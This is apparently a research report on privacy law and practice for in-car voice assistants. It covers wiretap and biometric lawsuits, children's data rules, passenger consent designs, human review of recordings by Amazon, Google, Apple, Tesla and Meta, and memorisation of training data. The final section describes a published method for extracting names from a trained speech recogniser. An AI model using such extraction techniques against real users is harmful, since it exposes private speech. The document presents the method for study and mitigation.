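The plaintiff also argues that breaking California's law is the wrongful act that removes the federal one-party exception. If courts accept this, a company couldn't rely on the driver's consent under federal law wherever state law required everyone's consent. The federal exception depends on the purpose of the recording, so Granola could answer that its purpose was to take notes, not to break California law, though keeping the words afterwards to train a model is harder to describe as taking notes.

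### Two defences that worked

On 7 July 2026, Judge Noel Wise dismissed *Thele v. Google*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Google had switched on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. To have standing in federal court, plaintiffs must have suffered a concrete injury, but these plaintiffs had described what Gemini could access without identifying anything it had accessed (Wen). Wise gave them 21 days to file an amended complaint (Reuters, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, 2026), and they have since done so.

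The friend on the clinic trip would find the first part of that ruling harder to overcome than an account holder would. She has no activity history to search, so she would struggle to show that a company holds her words. Judge Wise also refused to consider an injunction because the plaintiffs could disable the feature themselves. This second part of the ruling would help the friend, because she can't change a setting in the driver's account.

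Car owners sued Honda, Toyota, Volkswagen and General Motors because the dashboard systems in their cars copied text messages and call logs from connected phones. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in November 2023. Smalley (2023) explains in *Court rules automakers can record and intercept owner text messages* that Washington state's privacy law requires an injury to the plaintiff's business, person or reputation.

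The headline overstates the ruling, which was based on the lack of an injury and so didn't give carmakers a general right to record. The court also applied Washington's statute, not California's. Still, the case shows how a bystander can lose without a court finding that she consented. The people who had sent those texts were in much the same position as the friend, with their words stored in someone else's car.

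### A recording is not yet a voiceprint

Software creates a voiceprint from a recording by measuring pitch, tone, cadence and speech patterns to tell one speaker from another. Barnes & Thornburg warn that using software to attribute speech to a particular person may create a "biometric identifier" under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA).

Illinois regulates voiceprints more strictly than other states regulate recordings. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long. It must also get a written release from the person or their "legally authorized representative" (the statute's term, quoted in *Hyundai Data Sharing Lawsuit Dismissed*). The father could presumably sign for his son, but he can't sign for his friend, and a dashboard notice wouldn't meet the requirements for either of them. People can sue for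 $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

*Zaluda v. Apple*, a lawsuit over Siri, tests whether BIPA applies to companies that only turn speech into text. Apple's speech recognition "automatically and uniformly" computes feature vectors, lists of numbers describing the sound, from everything a user says. The plaintiffs say those vectors can identify the speaker. On 29 January 2026, a state judge in Chicago allowed the case to proceed as a class action, as Maatman, Ryan and Zmick report in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*. Apple's estimates suggest that Illinois has 2.6 to 3.9 million Siri users.

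Apple could reasonably reply that the vectors are meant to distinguish words, not speakers. But such vectors usually retain some information about who was speaking, and the plaintiffs argue that they count as voiceprints if they could be used to identify someone. If the plaintiffs win, the same reasoning would apply to almost any assistant with speech recognition, and to passengers as well as drivers. Class certification only lets the users bring their claims together, and the court has yet to decide what counts as a voiceprint.

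Meta faces a similar dispute in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*. An Illinois woman claims that Meta took her voiceprint when she used audio functions on Facebook and Messenger. Meta answered that it had only recordings and never used them to identify her. Judge Illston refused to decide the case in Meta's favour. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the parties still dispute whether Meta held the recordings in a way that could identify her.

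Amazon's case is different because customers who enrolled in Alexa's Voice ID authorised Amazon to "create, use, improve, and store your Voice ID". They also read out several phrases so that Alexa could recognise them. The plaintiffs object that the word "voiceprint" and the statute's two other terms never appeared on the screens, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. About 1.18 million people with Illinois billing addresses enrolled between 2017 and 2023. At one violation each, damages would be $1.18 billion if Amazon was negligent and $5.9 billion if it was reckless.

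The eventual figure is likely to be far lower. Illinois changed its law in 2024 so that a person can recover damages only once, not for every scan. A federal appeals court has since applied the change to older cases, and experts quoted in Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) expect smaller settlements. An update to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) reports that the two sides had not settled by early October 2026 and were preparing for a second mediation on October 29.

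### The child passenger who sued

In March 2023 a minor known as A.P. and her guardian, Carlos Pena, sued Cerence, the speech supplier that receives voice data from Hyundai and Kia. They alleged that its software had recorded, analysed and stored their voiceprints without notice or consent while they were travelling in a car (Biometric Update's *Voiceprint BIPA case filed against Cerence*).

No court has decided whether that happened or whether it was unlawful. A state judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2024. Cerence (2026) told investors that the same court held a class certification hearing on 5 May 2026 and that a parallel federal case was still pending.

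The plaintiffs at first wanted to represent anyone in Illinois whose voiceprint Cerence had collected or stored. By then they had narrowed this to people who had owned or leased a car with the technology, or created a user profile in one, in exchange for Cerence withdrawing two motions. People who were only ever passengers would now get nothing from the lawsuit, although a passenger started it. A.P. and Pena left the federal half of the case in June 2024, according to a docket entry on Law360.

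The same thing has happened to bystanders elsewhere:

| Case | People included at first | Class as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| *Pena v. Cerence* | Anyone in Illinois whose voiceprint Cerence collected or stored | Proposed: owners, lessees and people who created profiles |
| Alexa Voice ID | Also people without an Alexa account whom a device recorded | People in Illinois for whom Amazon created a voiceprint |
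| *Garner v. Amazon* | People who registered a device, and people living with someone else's | People who registered a device |
| *Zaluda v. Apple* | Illinois residents who used Siri | The same |

According to Legal Newsline, the original Alexa complaint objected to recording anyone who happened to be within range of the device. Akin Gump counted it among several 2019 lawsuits with separate groups for minors or bystanders.

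*Garner v. Amazon* concerns recordings rather than voiceprints. The plaintiffs say that Alexa recorded them without a wake word and that Amazon kept the recordings indefinitely and used them for its own commercial benefit, according to Labaton, one of the law firms representing them. In July 2025, Judge Robert Lasnik certified a nationwide class of people with registered devices but refused to certify one for people without registered devices (Curley, 2025, *Some Class Certs. Granted In Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit*).

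The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) narrowed the case considerably. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that the judge found Amazon had disclosed the possibility of accidental activations. People who registered a device had at least a chance to read that disclosure, but others living in the same house may never have seen it, so the two groups need different treatment. The judge also distinguished among unregistered users.

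Few rulings favour passengers, probably in large part because companies keep lists of account holders but not of passengers. A class action needs members whom a court can identify. A passenger could still sue alone, but she would need proof that the recording exists and a lawyer willing to take a claim worth a few thousand dollars. The shortage of such rulings is therefore weak evidence that recording passengers is lawful.

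### Children's speech

In *United States v. Amazon.com* (2023), the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default, and of keeping transcripts even after parents had asked it to delete their children's data. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The FTC argued that the recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. The order bars Amazon from creating or improving products with voice recordings that customers have asked it to delete.

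The law behind that case is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, which covers children under 13. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Three of them matter for a voice assistant:

- Voiceprints now count as a child's personal information. Audio containing a child's voice already did.
- A company needs separate permission from a parent before disclosing a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing it to train AI is not integral.
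- A company may not keep a child's data indefinitely, and needs a written policy with a deletion timetable.

The rule also lets a company record a child's spoken request without a parent's permission if it uses the audio only to answer the request and deletes it immediately afterwards. This would cover a child asking a car to play a song. The exception does not apply if the company keeps the recording for training.

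These protections may not cover the 12-year-old on the clinic trip, because COPPA applies only to services directed to children and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. A carmaker can argue that its assistant is for drivers, and the fine print for Gemini in GM's cars marks it as 18+. An enforcer could reply that GM advertises the same service with a request for music to suit the children in the car. The company may also gain actual knowledge, and so become subject to the law, if a human reviewer hears a boy mention Lincoln Middle School.

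A company that never checks for children's voices can more easily deny knowing about them, which gives it a reason not to check. An auditor should ask what reviewers do when they hear a child. Reviewers should delete the clip and record the deletion, rather than label it "child" and send it on.

A father driving his son and two other boys to football can give permission for his son but not for the other two. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) doesn't protect any of the three who has turned 13.

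### If everyone has to agree

The most respectful design would ask everybody at the start of each trip and train only if they all said yes. Its cost is easy to work out. Suppose that 30% of people would opt in and that they decide independently. The chance that all three people on the clinic trip agree is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. The company could use about one such trip in 37.

People in the same car don't decide independently, though. If the father answers for both himself and his son, there are only two decisions, and the figure rises to 9%. If passengers always copied the driver, it would be 30%. A result close to 30% should worry the company, because it would suggest that passengers were going along with the driver rather than choosing for themselves. Refusing is awkward in someone else's car, especially for someone getting a favour, and refusing just before a trip to a clinic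 might attract attention.

The rule also changes what the company collects. At the same 30% consent rate, it could use 30% of trips with only a driver but about 2.7% of trips with three people. Its training set would be short of overlapping voices, the material engineers most want. The company should fill that gap by paying volunteers to talk over each other, rather than by using recordings without asking everyone in the car.

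Asking aloud on every trip would also soon annoy people. The experts consulted for *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), a study of spoken consent for voice assistants, favoured asking people to make as few decisions as possible. A spoken yes also does not satisfy Illinois law, which requires a written release for a voiceprint.

### Designs that don't ask everyone

It would be much easier for the car to play a short message saying that the assistant is recording and that the company may train AI on what people say. Companies in Europe have to inform passengers anyway. Under US wiretap laws, someone who hears a clear notice and keeps talking may have consented by implication, although Thompson's complaint shows the risk of vague wording. But the friend would have to choose between being recorded and not talking about her illness, even though she may have wanted company so that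 she could talk about it. The company would also still need a parent's permission for the boy.

A guest mode lets drivers tell the assistant to stop keeping recordings while they have passengers. This fails mainly because drivers have to remember to turn it on, and the smart speaker research suggests that people seldom use such controls. Drivers also have little reason to use it, since the benefit goes to their passengers. It would help to make guest mode the default and have drivers switch retention on when they are alone.

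A more technical approach is to enrol the driver's voice and discard every other. But to tell that the friend's voice isn't the driver's, the software must analyse it and compare the result with his. If that result could identify her, Illinois might treat it as a voiceprint for which she never signed a release, even though its only purpose was to leave her out. A complaint filed in September 2026 makes a similar claim about Zoom's meeting assistant, alleging that it collects participants' voiceprints without consent (Richards (2026), in *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*).

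The carmaker would be in a better position if the software compared voices entirely in the car and erased the friend's pattern straight away. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Samsung's win against phone and tablet users because they hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data. That reasoning helps a company that never receives the patterns, but not one that compares voices on its own servers. The software will also make mistakes, most often when two people talk at once, which is when the friend most needs it.

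A car with several microphones can instead separate people by where they sit. It can compare when a sound reaches each microphone and keep only speech from the driver's seat. This needs no voiceprint, but it also picks up passengers who lean forward or speak loudly.

The company could also exclude from training any clip with more than one speaker. Software can often detect overlapping speech or a change of voice without identifying the speakers. But the only voice in a clip may not be the driver's. If the assistant activates by mistake while the driver is silent, the clip might contain only his friend describing her biopsy, and the filter would let it through.

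Unlike home speakers, many cars already have sensors that detect whether someone is sitting in a seat or wearing a seatbelt. A carmaker could use these to exclude the whole trip from training whenever anyone but the driver is in the car, without analysing voices or relying on the driver to remember anything. A bag on the passenger seat might exclude a trip unnecessarily, but that does no harm. Older cars may not detect people in the back, and seat sensors can't detect a caller on the speakerphone, so the company would have to exclude calls separately.

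This looks like the most defensible arrangement when combined with an opt-in for drivers and paid volunteers for overlapping speech, but it still doesn't cover people the driver talks about. A driver alone in the car might ask the assistant what to cook for a friend who has just been diagnosed with breast cancer, and give her name. The recording would then include her diagnosis, though only the driver had consented to its use.

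## Human review of recordings: harms and controls

The friend on the clinic trip might mind a stranger hearing her talk about her biopsy more than she minds the recording being used to train a speech recogniser. If the company picks the recording for human review, both can happen. Few customers knew about this review before 2019, and most of what the public now knows about it comes from reviewers who talked to journalists.

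### Why companies have people listen

A speech recogniser learns from correct transcripts, which people have to supply. In 2019, Amazon's reviewers were transcribing requests as routine as turning off the lights or playing Taylor Swift, according to *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019).

People also listen to recordings to find out why an assistant failed. In CBS News' *"You should feel weird" about Amazon listening to what you say*, the journalist Nick Thompson gave the example of someone who asks for wrapping paper and gets "raccoon paper" on their shopping list. A reviewer who plays the clip can tell whether the speaker mumbled or the software transcribed clear speech incorrectly.

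Reviewers also rate the assistant's answers. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), Apple said its reviewers had been checking whether the user meant to wake Siri, whether Siri heard the request correctly, and whether it responded appropriately. With assistants built on language models, reviewers may also look for dangerous or offensive answers.

Companies need people to measure progress as well. The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

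word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

Suppose the driver said "quickest route to Marlow Street Cancer Clinic" and the software wrote "quickest route to Marlowe's tree cancer clinic". Two of the seven words are wrong, so the word error rate is 2/7, or about 29%. Calculating this requires knowing what he actually said, and software that transcribed him wrongly the first time may not detect the error. The rate also gives an error in "to" the same weight as an error in any word of the clinic's name, which is one reason companies have people judge the assistant's answer as well as the transcript.

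### From a clip to a training label

The Flemish broadcaster VRT NWS got a look at Google's review system in 2019 through a subcontractor's employee. Going by VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, the clinic recording would have passed through it roughly like this:

1. The software has trouble with the request, so the clip joins a list for review.
2. Google's system removes the user name and puts a serial number in its place.
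3. A subcontractor's reviewer logs in, opens the clip and sees the transcript that the software produced.
4. The reviewer plays the audio, corrects the text down to coughs and pauses, and notes whether the speaker is a man, a woman or a child.
5. If the reviewer can't spell the name of the clinic or the school, they look it up on Google or Facebook.
6. The corrected text becomes the label for that audio. In training, engineers adjust the recogniser so that it gives the corrected words a higher probability when it hears similar sounds.

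Google described the fourth step differently in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*, saying that it tells reviewers not to transcribe background conversations. Reviewers who follow that rule will leave the friend's diagnosis out of the transcript, but they still have to hear her before they can decide that she is in the background.

One Google contractor transcribed about 1,000 clips a week, according to Fox News, or a little over two minutes per clip in a 40-hour week. At that pace, transcribing the 40,000 accidental clips a week in the earlier fleet example would take 40 people, although two or three could listen to them all. This makes transcription expensive and gives companies a financial reason to send it where labour is cheap.

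### The 2019 disclosures

Bloomberg reported on 10 April 2019 that thousands of employees and contractors, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania, were listening to Alexa recordings. Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* summarises the findings. Reviewers had to transcribe clips even when Alexa had started recording by mistake, and one of them estimated that each reviewer got up to 100 such clips a day. Two workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance, they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

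Amazon acknowledged the practice but said that the sample was extremely small and that reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify a person or account. But according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Amazon listens in to Alexa recordings to “improve the customer experience”* (2019), each recording came with the customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number. Amazon's statement might be defensible if reviewers couldn't look up those numbers, but the first name could still help a reviewer who also heard an address identify the customer.

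Some of Bloomberg's sources on the Alexa team later worried that staff had more access to customers' data than they needed. Hypebeast's *Amazon Employees Who are Listening to You Also Know Where You Live* (2019) reports that there was no clear sign that anyone had tracked down a customer.

The evidence about Google Assistant is stronger because VRT NWS journalists heard the recordings. In July 2019 they listened to more than a thousand clips and judged that 153 should not have been recorded because nobody had said "Okay Google". These included bedroom conversations, arguments, and professional phone calls full of private details. The journalists traced some of the speakers and played them the clips. One man confirmed that the voice was his, and a couple recognised their son and grandchild.

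That means about 15% of the clips were recorded by accident. This isn't a false-activation rate, because the clips came from a queue that favoured speech that was difficult for the software to process. But it does show that Google's protections failed to keep many accidental recordings from human reviewers.

Later that month, the Guardian reported on human review of Siri recordings. Contractors regularly heard medical details, criminal activity and sexual encounters, and some clips came with contacts and locations, according to Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019). VentureBeat reported that accidental recordings could last up to 30 seconds and that the sound of a zipper or the word "Syria" could activate Siri. Contractor turnover was high, so more people had heard such clips than were employed at any one time.

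Apple and Google both put the share of recordings under human review at around 0.2%, though Apple said its own share was below that. Any one request is therefore unlikely to be reviewed, but at that rate reviewers would hear two million clips from a billion requests.

### What the companies and authorities did next

Google's main privacy regulator in the EU is Ireland's, but the data protection authority in Hamburg (HmbBfDI) used Article 66 of the GDPR, an emergency power that lets another regulator stop the use of data for up to three months. This was apparently the first use of that power, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings*. The Hamburg authority warned that the devices put household members and guests at risk as well as owners, according to The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings*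 (2019).

HmbBfDI banned the reviews for three months and Google complied, according to the regulator's annual report, *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2019* (2020). But Google said it had told the regulator on 26 July that it had already stopped, so the leak may have done more than the ban to stop the reviews. For the reviews to restart, HmbBfDI required that users opt in to the storage of their audio and that Google warn them about false activations. European regulators also agreed to write common rules for voice assistants, which became the EDPB's 2021 guidelines.

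In *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* (September 2019), Google apologised and said it had paused human transcription worldwide. It would review a user's audio again only if they reconfirmed the setting after seeing a new warning that people might listen. This was better than relying on old consent from customers who hadn't known about the reviewers.

Apple suspended its human review of Siri recordings, then apologised in August 2019. It said it would stop keeping audio by default, ask users to opt in, and let only its own employees listen. But it would keep using computer-generated transcripts, and SiliconANGLE's *Apple apologizes for human reviews of Siri conversations, will make program opt-in* (2019) noted that users still couldn't opt out of quality checks entirely. Amazon's customers could already opt out, but only by finding and switching off two settings in the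 Alexa app.

Lawsuits took much longer to resolve. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025, and Google agreed to pay $68 million in January 2026. Both cases concerned recordings that started without a wake word, and both included claims that private speech had influenced the ads people saw. The two companies denied wrongdoing.

The claims about advertising are the least well supported. HmbBfDI set up a laboratory in early 2019 to test complaints that phones were listening to conversations to choose ads, and by the end of the year it hadn't confirmed a single case of unauthorised microphone use. It found assistants harder to inspect than ordinary apps, so its result doesn't rule out the claims against Siri or Google Assistant. The settlements aren't evidence for those claims, since companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

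In October 2025, Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry into Siri after the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a complaint. The complaint drew on the account of Thomas Le Bonniec, who had reviewed Siri recordings for an Apple subcontractor in Ireland. Opening an inquiry does not mean that prosecutors have found wrongdoing.

### Tesla's cameras

The best-known case involving cars concerns images and videos rather than speech. In April 2023, Reuters reported, citing nine former employees, that groups of Tesla employees had privately shared images and videos from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022. Tesla had people label such material to train its driving software, and some of them shared clips on an internal messaging system. One clip reportedly showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a car hitting a child on a bicycle.

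Tesla had told customers that camera recordings stayed anonymous, but several former employees said their software could show where a recording was made. Reuters didn't obtain any of the shared images, and some other former employees said they had seen colleagues share material only for work. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' questions. The account is credible because so many people gave it, though it rests on their testimony.

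If the account is right, Tesla's controls failed at a very basic level, because labellers could copy material out of the labelling tool and send it to people with no reason to see it. A carmaker that reviews speech needs a tool that prevents this, since an audio clip is even easier to forward than a video.

### Chatbots and smart glasses

Contractors also read what people type to chatbots. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), a Fortune article, draws on Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers Meta hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier. The workers said that users' conversations included real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Removing the account name from a conversation does little to hide a user's identity if they have typed their name into it.

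In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published interviews with workers at Sama, a company in Nairobi that labelled data for Meta's smart glasses. The workers said they had seen bank details and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. The review covered speech too. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* mentions audio from the glasses, and eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* explains that annotators read transcripts to check whether the assistant had answered correctly. Techweez (2026) lists recorded conversations among the material that Sama's centre handles.

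Meta acknowledged that it sometimes uses contractors and said that it first filters the data to protect people's privacy. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*, the workers could still see faces, bodies and personal documents. These accounts could both be true if the filter misses a lot. Meta's statement didn't include the filter's failure rate, which a company that relies on a filter should be able to provide.

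It isn't entirely clear what the wearers agreed to. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) says the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder points out that Meta's assistant also has to process speech and images to work, that users can't turn this processing off, and that the terms allow Meta to share the data with third parties. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (August 2026) relayed a newer Guardian investigation, which found that some images sent to Meta AI can end up with human contractors.

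The wearer's opt-in did not protect one person Gioino mentions, the partner of a wearer who had left the glasses on a bedside table. Her position is similar to that of the friend in the car. Customers sued Meta in March 2026, and the amended complaint also refers to bystanders, according to Fortune (2026). Regulators in the UK and Kenya have also asked questions.

The public record on these cases is uneven:

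| Product | What the company acknowledged | What workers or plaintiffs allege | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | People transcribe a small sample | Reviewers heard a possible assault and got no help | No ruling on the review itself |
| Google Assistant | Reviewers hear about 0.2% of clips; one leaked some | Accidental recordings influenced ads | Three-month ban; $68 million settlement |
| Siri | Reviewers heard under 0.2%; Apple fell short of its ideals | Contractors often heard intimate accidental clips | $95 million settlement; Paris inquiry |
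| Tesla cameras | Tesla didn't respond to Reuters | Employees shared customers' images for fun | No public finding on the sharing |
| Meta glasses | Contractors sometimes review filtered data | Filters failed and marketing misled buyers | Lawsuit and regulators' inquiries |

No court appears to have ruled that human review of assistant recordings is unlawful in itself. There is no reasonable doubt that people listened to recordings, and that some of what they heard was intimate and had been recorded by accident.

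### Harms to the people recorded

Being overheard is a harm even if it has no further consequences, and the person overheard should decide whether she minds. Many people would dismiss this harm because the reviewer is far away and will soon forget the clip, which is true in most cases.

A more concrete danger is that people who hear the recordings will recognize the speakers. VRT NWS found speakers from addresses and other details in the clips, without any account data. Reviewers may do the same unintentionally, because looking up an unfamiliar name often reveals who is speaking. A reviewer in the same city might well know somebody in the clinic recording.

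Recordings can also leak. VRT NWS could report on Google's programme only because a reviewer broke Google's security rules, as Google complained. The leak was in the public interest, and the journalists seem to have handled the recordings carefully. But a less scrupulous reviewer with the same access could have passed them to a blackmailer.

People might say less if they know that somebody may be listening, even if no reviewer ever hears them. There is less evidence for this harm. A small interview study by Taheri and colleagues suggests it, but the study didn't isolate the effect of human review.

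### Harms to reviewers

Reviewers can be harmed by what they hear and by the conditions they work under. One of VRT NWS's sources had to transcribe a recording of a woman who was definitely in distress, and there were no clear guidelines for such cases. Google's specific instructions covered only account numbers and passwords.

Removing the speaker's identity from a clip protects them from nosy reviewers, but it also means that a reviewer who hears an assault can't send help. A company could solve this by keeping the link between clip and account in a separate system that only a small emergency team can open, and only after logging a reason. Most emergencies will be long over by the time anyone reviews the clip, so reviewers also need someone to talk to about what they hear.

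The Sama workers said the footage distressed them, but the job paid better than most of their alternatives. Non-disclosure agreements discouraged them from talking about it. After the Swedish reports, Meta ended the contract, and Sama made 1,108 people redundant with six days' notice. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement called the decision retaliation. The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

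Press coverage often cites findings about Sama's earlier work for Facebook, where moderators watched graphic violence and sexual abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. According to The Next Web, 81% of the 144 moderators who were clinically assessed had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Those figures shouldn't be applied to people who transcribe requests for directions, because moderators see a stream of material already flagged as terrible, and those who went for an assessment may have been the worst affected. The figures do show how badly a contractor can fail its staff when the client company is far away.

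### What automated checks miss

There is good reason to keep some human review, because an assistant can sound confident when it is wrong, and another model may make the same mistake. For example, a driver might tell the assistant that his chest hurts and ask for the quickest way home. If the assistant simply gives him directions, automated checks of the transcript and the route will find no fault, because both are correct. A human reviewer would see at once that the assistant should have suggested calling an ambulance.

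Review also helps people the software serves badly. If a recogniser fails on an accent, its transcripts of those speakers are unreliable, so someone who understands the accent has to correct them. Paid volunteers might not fully replace customers as a source of recordings. Richard Ford, chief scientist at the security company Forcepoint, told Newcomb he doubted volunteers would produce truly realistic data.

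This argument justifies less listening than it may seem to. Suppose that a dangerous fault affects one request in 1,000, and that reviewers recognise it whenever they hear it. If they check a random sample of 3,000 clips, the chance that they find at least one example is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. A company could easily get 3,000 clips from drivers who had agreed to review. For a fault that affects one request in a million, it would need about three million clips, and at that point it makes more sense to follow up complaints and test the assistant with scripted requests. Training a recogniser takes far more transcribed speech than finding common faults does, so a company that defends large-scale review as a safety measure is probably defending two programmes at once.

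### Controls and their weak points

Opt-in sampling is the most important control on whose speech reviewers hear. It protects drivers if the consent screen says that people may listen to the recordings, as Google's did after 2019, and doesn't just mention "improvement". To protect passengers, the company must also exclude trips with more than one person. Drivers who opt in may also differ from those who don't, so engineers should check that the sample still covers the accents they are worried about.

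Companies can remove false activations before human review only if their software recognises them. Google said in 2019 that its assistant already deleted audio as soon as it detected an accidental activation, but VRT NWS still heard 153 such clips. Apple promised to delete any recording found to be accidental, which means that an employee may have listened to it first. A stricter filter would discard every clip without a clear wake word, but the company would lose some genuine requests and find it harder to study false activations.

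Redaction before review uses software to find names, numbers and addresses and bleep them out. But clips often go to review because the software couldn't understand them, and it can't remove a name it didn't recognise. Redaction would also leave most of the friend's story intact.

Software can alter voices so that a reviewer wouldn't recognise a neighbour. The reviewer hears only the altered copy and the model can learn from the original, so the model loses little accuracy if the words stay clear. However, altering a voice may hide a child's age or make an accent harder to follow, and the reviewer still hears what people say.

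Limiting clip length helps mainly when the company also splits each recording among reviewers. If one reviewer gets a clinic's name and another gets a remark about an employer, neither can connect the two. Short clips alone aren't safe, because "the biopsy found cancer" takes about two seconds to say. People who rate answers also need more context than people who transcribe words, so the company can't apply the same limit to both jobs.

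In a secure room, reviewers work without phones and on computers that can't copy files or reach the open internet. This would have prevented much of what Tesla's employees reportedly did. Reviewers would need a map and a list of place names inside the tool so that they don't have to look people up on Facebook. One drawback is that contractors can't do this work from home. Another is that secrecy also protects the company from embarrassment. The public learned about these programmes when it did only because some reviewers broke the rules, so a company that uses secure rooms should give reviewers a protected way to report problems to a regulator.

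Access logs record who opened which clip and when. They can expose a reviewer who plays the same clip ten times or opens clips outside their queue, but they can't stop a reviewer from recording a clip with a phone. Logs are also useless if nobody reads them. Asking what the last alert was and what happened to the person who caused it reveals more than asking whether logs exist.

Replacing contractors with employees, as Apple did, means fewer companies handle the recordings and makes it easier to give reviewers training, counselling and decent pay. It doesn't guarantee discretion, since the people who reportedly shared Tesla's images were Tesla employees. Consent screens sometimes present "only our employees" as a reassurance, but a friend of the user who was also recorded would have no reason to find it reassuring.

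Finally, models can do more of the labelling. Two different recognisers could transcribe each clip, and a person would hear only the clips where the transcripts differ. This might remove most routine clips from review, but reviewers would still hear the hardest ones, probably including the clinic recording. Both models might also produce the same wrong words, especially for an accent that neither had learned well, and the error would then become a training label.

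Some training methods do not require anyone to listen to recordings. Google says it uses federated learning, in which devices train the model and send back the changes, and ephemeral learning, in which a server trains the model on audio it holds only briefly. But it trains most of its speech models the conventional way, on audio samples collected with users' consent.

A company can test many of these controls together by planting a staged clip. Two actors record a conversation with an invented name, phone number and diagnosis, and the company feeds it into the review queue without warning the reviewers. The company can then check whether the filters caught the clip, how much of it a reviewer heard, whether the reviewer reported it, and whether the log shows everyone who opened it. If the invented name later appears in a training label, the redaction failed.

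## Limiting what a trained model can reveal

Even if no reviewer hears the clinic recording, a model trained on it might reproduce part of it for someone else. This would happen through memorisation, in which a model stores particular training examples closely enough that people can recover them. A company can keep recordings on a guarded server, but it usually wants to put the model into as many cars as possible. Researchers have been recovering names from speech recognisers since 2022. Their success depends heavily on what the attacker already knows, and most of them attacked models trained on public datasets, so it is hard to say how much a commercial car assistant would reveal.

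### How speech enters a model

The clinic recording could enter training in several forms. A speech recogniser needs the audio and a corrected transcript. An encoder, the part of a speech model that turns sound into lists of numbers, can learn from the audio alone. A language model can learn from the transcript or from a structured summary such as "destination: Marlow Street Cancer Clinic". If the driver rejects one answer and accepts another, the pair becomes preference data, which teaches a model which answers people prefer.

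Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make the training examples more probable. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as that a place name tends to follow "quickest route to". But no general pattern predicts that a particular woman has breast cancer and hasn't told her employer. If she says this in a training recording, the model can make her words more probable only by storing something specific to them.

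A language model can memorise a sentence that occurs only once in its training data. Google researchers planted test sentences in the training text of a language model attached to a speech recogniser, and could detect memorisation of sentences that occurred once among 300 million examples, according to *Om Thakkar*, the researcher's publications page at Google Research. Limiting how much any single example could change the model greatly reduced this memorisation. Repetition may matter less than expected. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on German hospital discharge summaries and found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it.

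Models seem less likely to repeat preference data word for word, at least when a company uses it indirectly. The usual indirect method is to train a reward model on the data to score answers, then train the assistant to score well. In tests on programming assistants, *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that the final model was unlikely to memorise the reward model's training data. Memorisation was more likely when the assistant learned directly from people's preferences.

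A reward model can still absorb facts about the people who gave the feedback. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on 25 random subsets of the same conversations. For each pair of answers, they compared the accuracy of models trained on that pair with the accuracy of models that weren't. On one dataset, the models had apparently memorised a trait of users with less education, most of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers didn't extract any conversations this way, but a company that keeps only ratings may be keeping personal information about its users.

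### Filling in a missing name

*Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) describes the first published method for extracting training data from a trained speech recogniser. The researchers trained a recogniser on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, then took roughly 9,600 training sentences in which a name followed "mister" and replaced the name with silence or noise. A recogniser that relied only on the sound would write nothing there. When silence replaced the name, this recogniser wrote the correct name in 11.8% of cases and some name from the training data in 55.2%.

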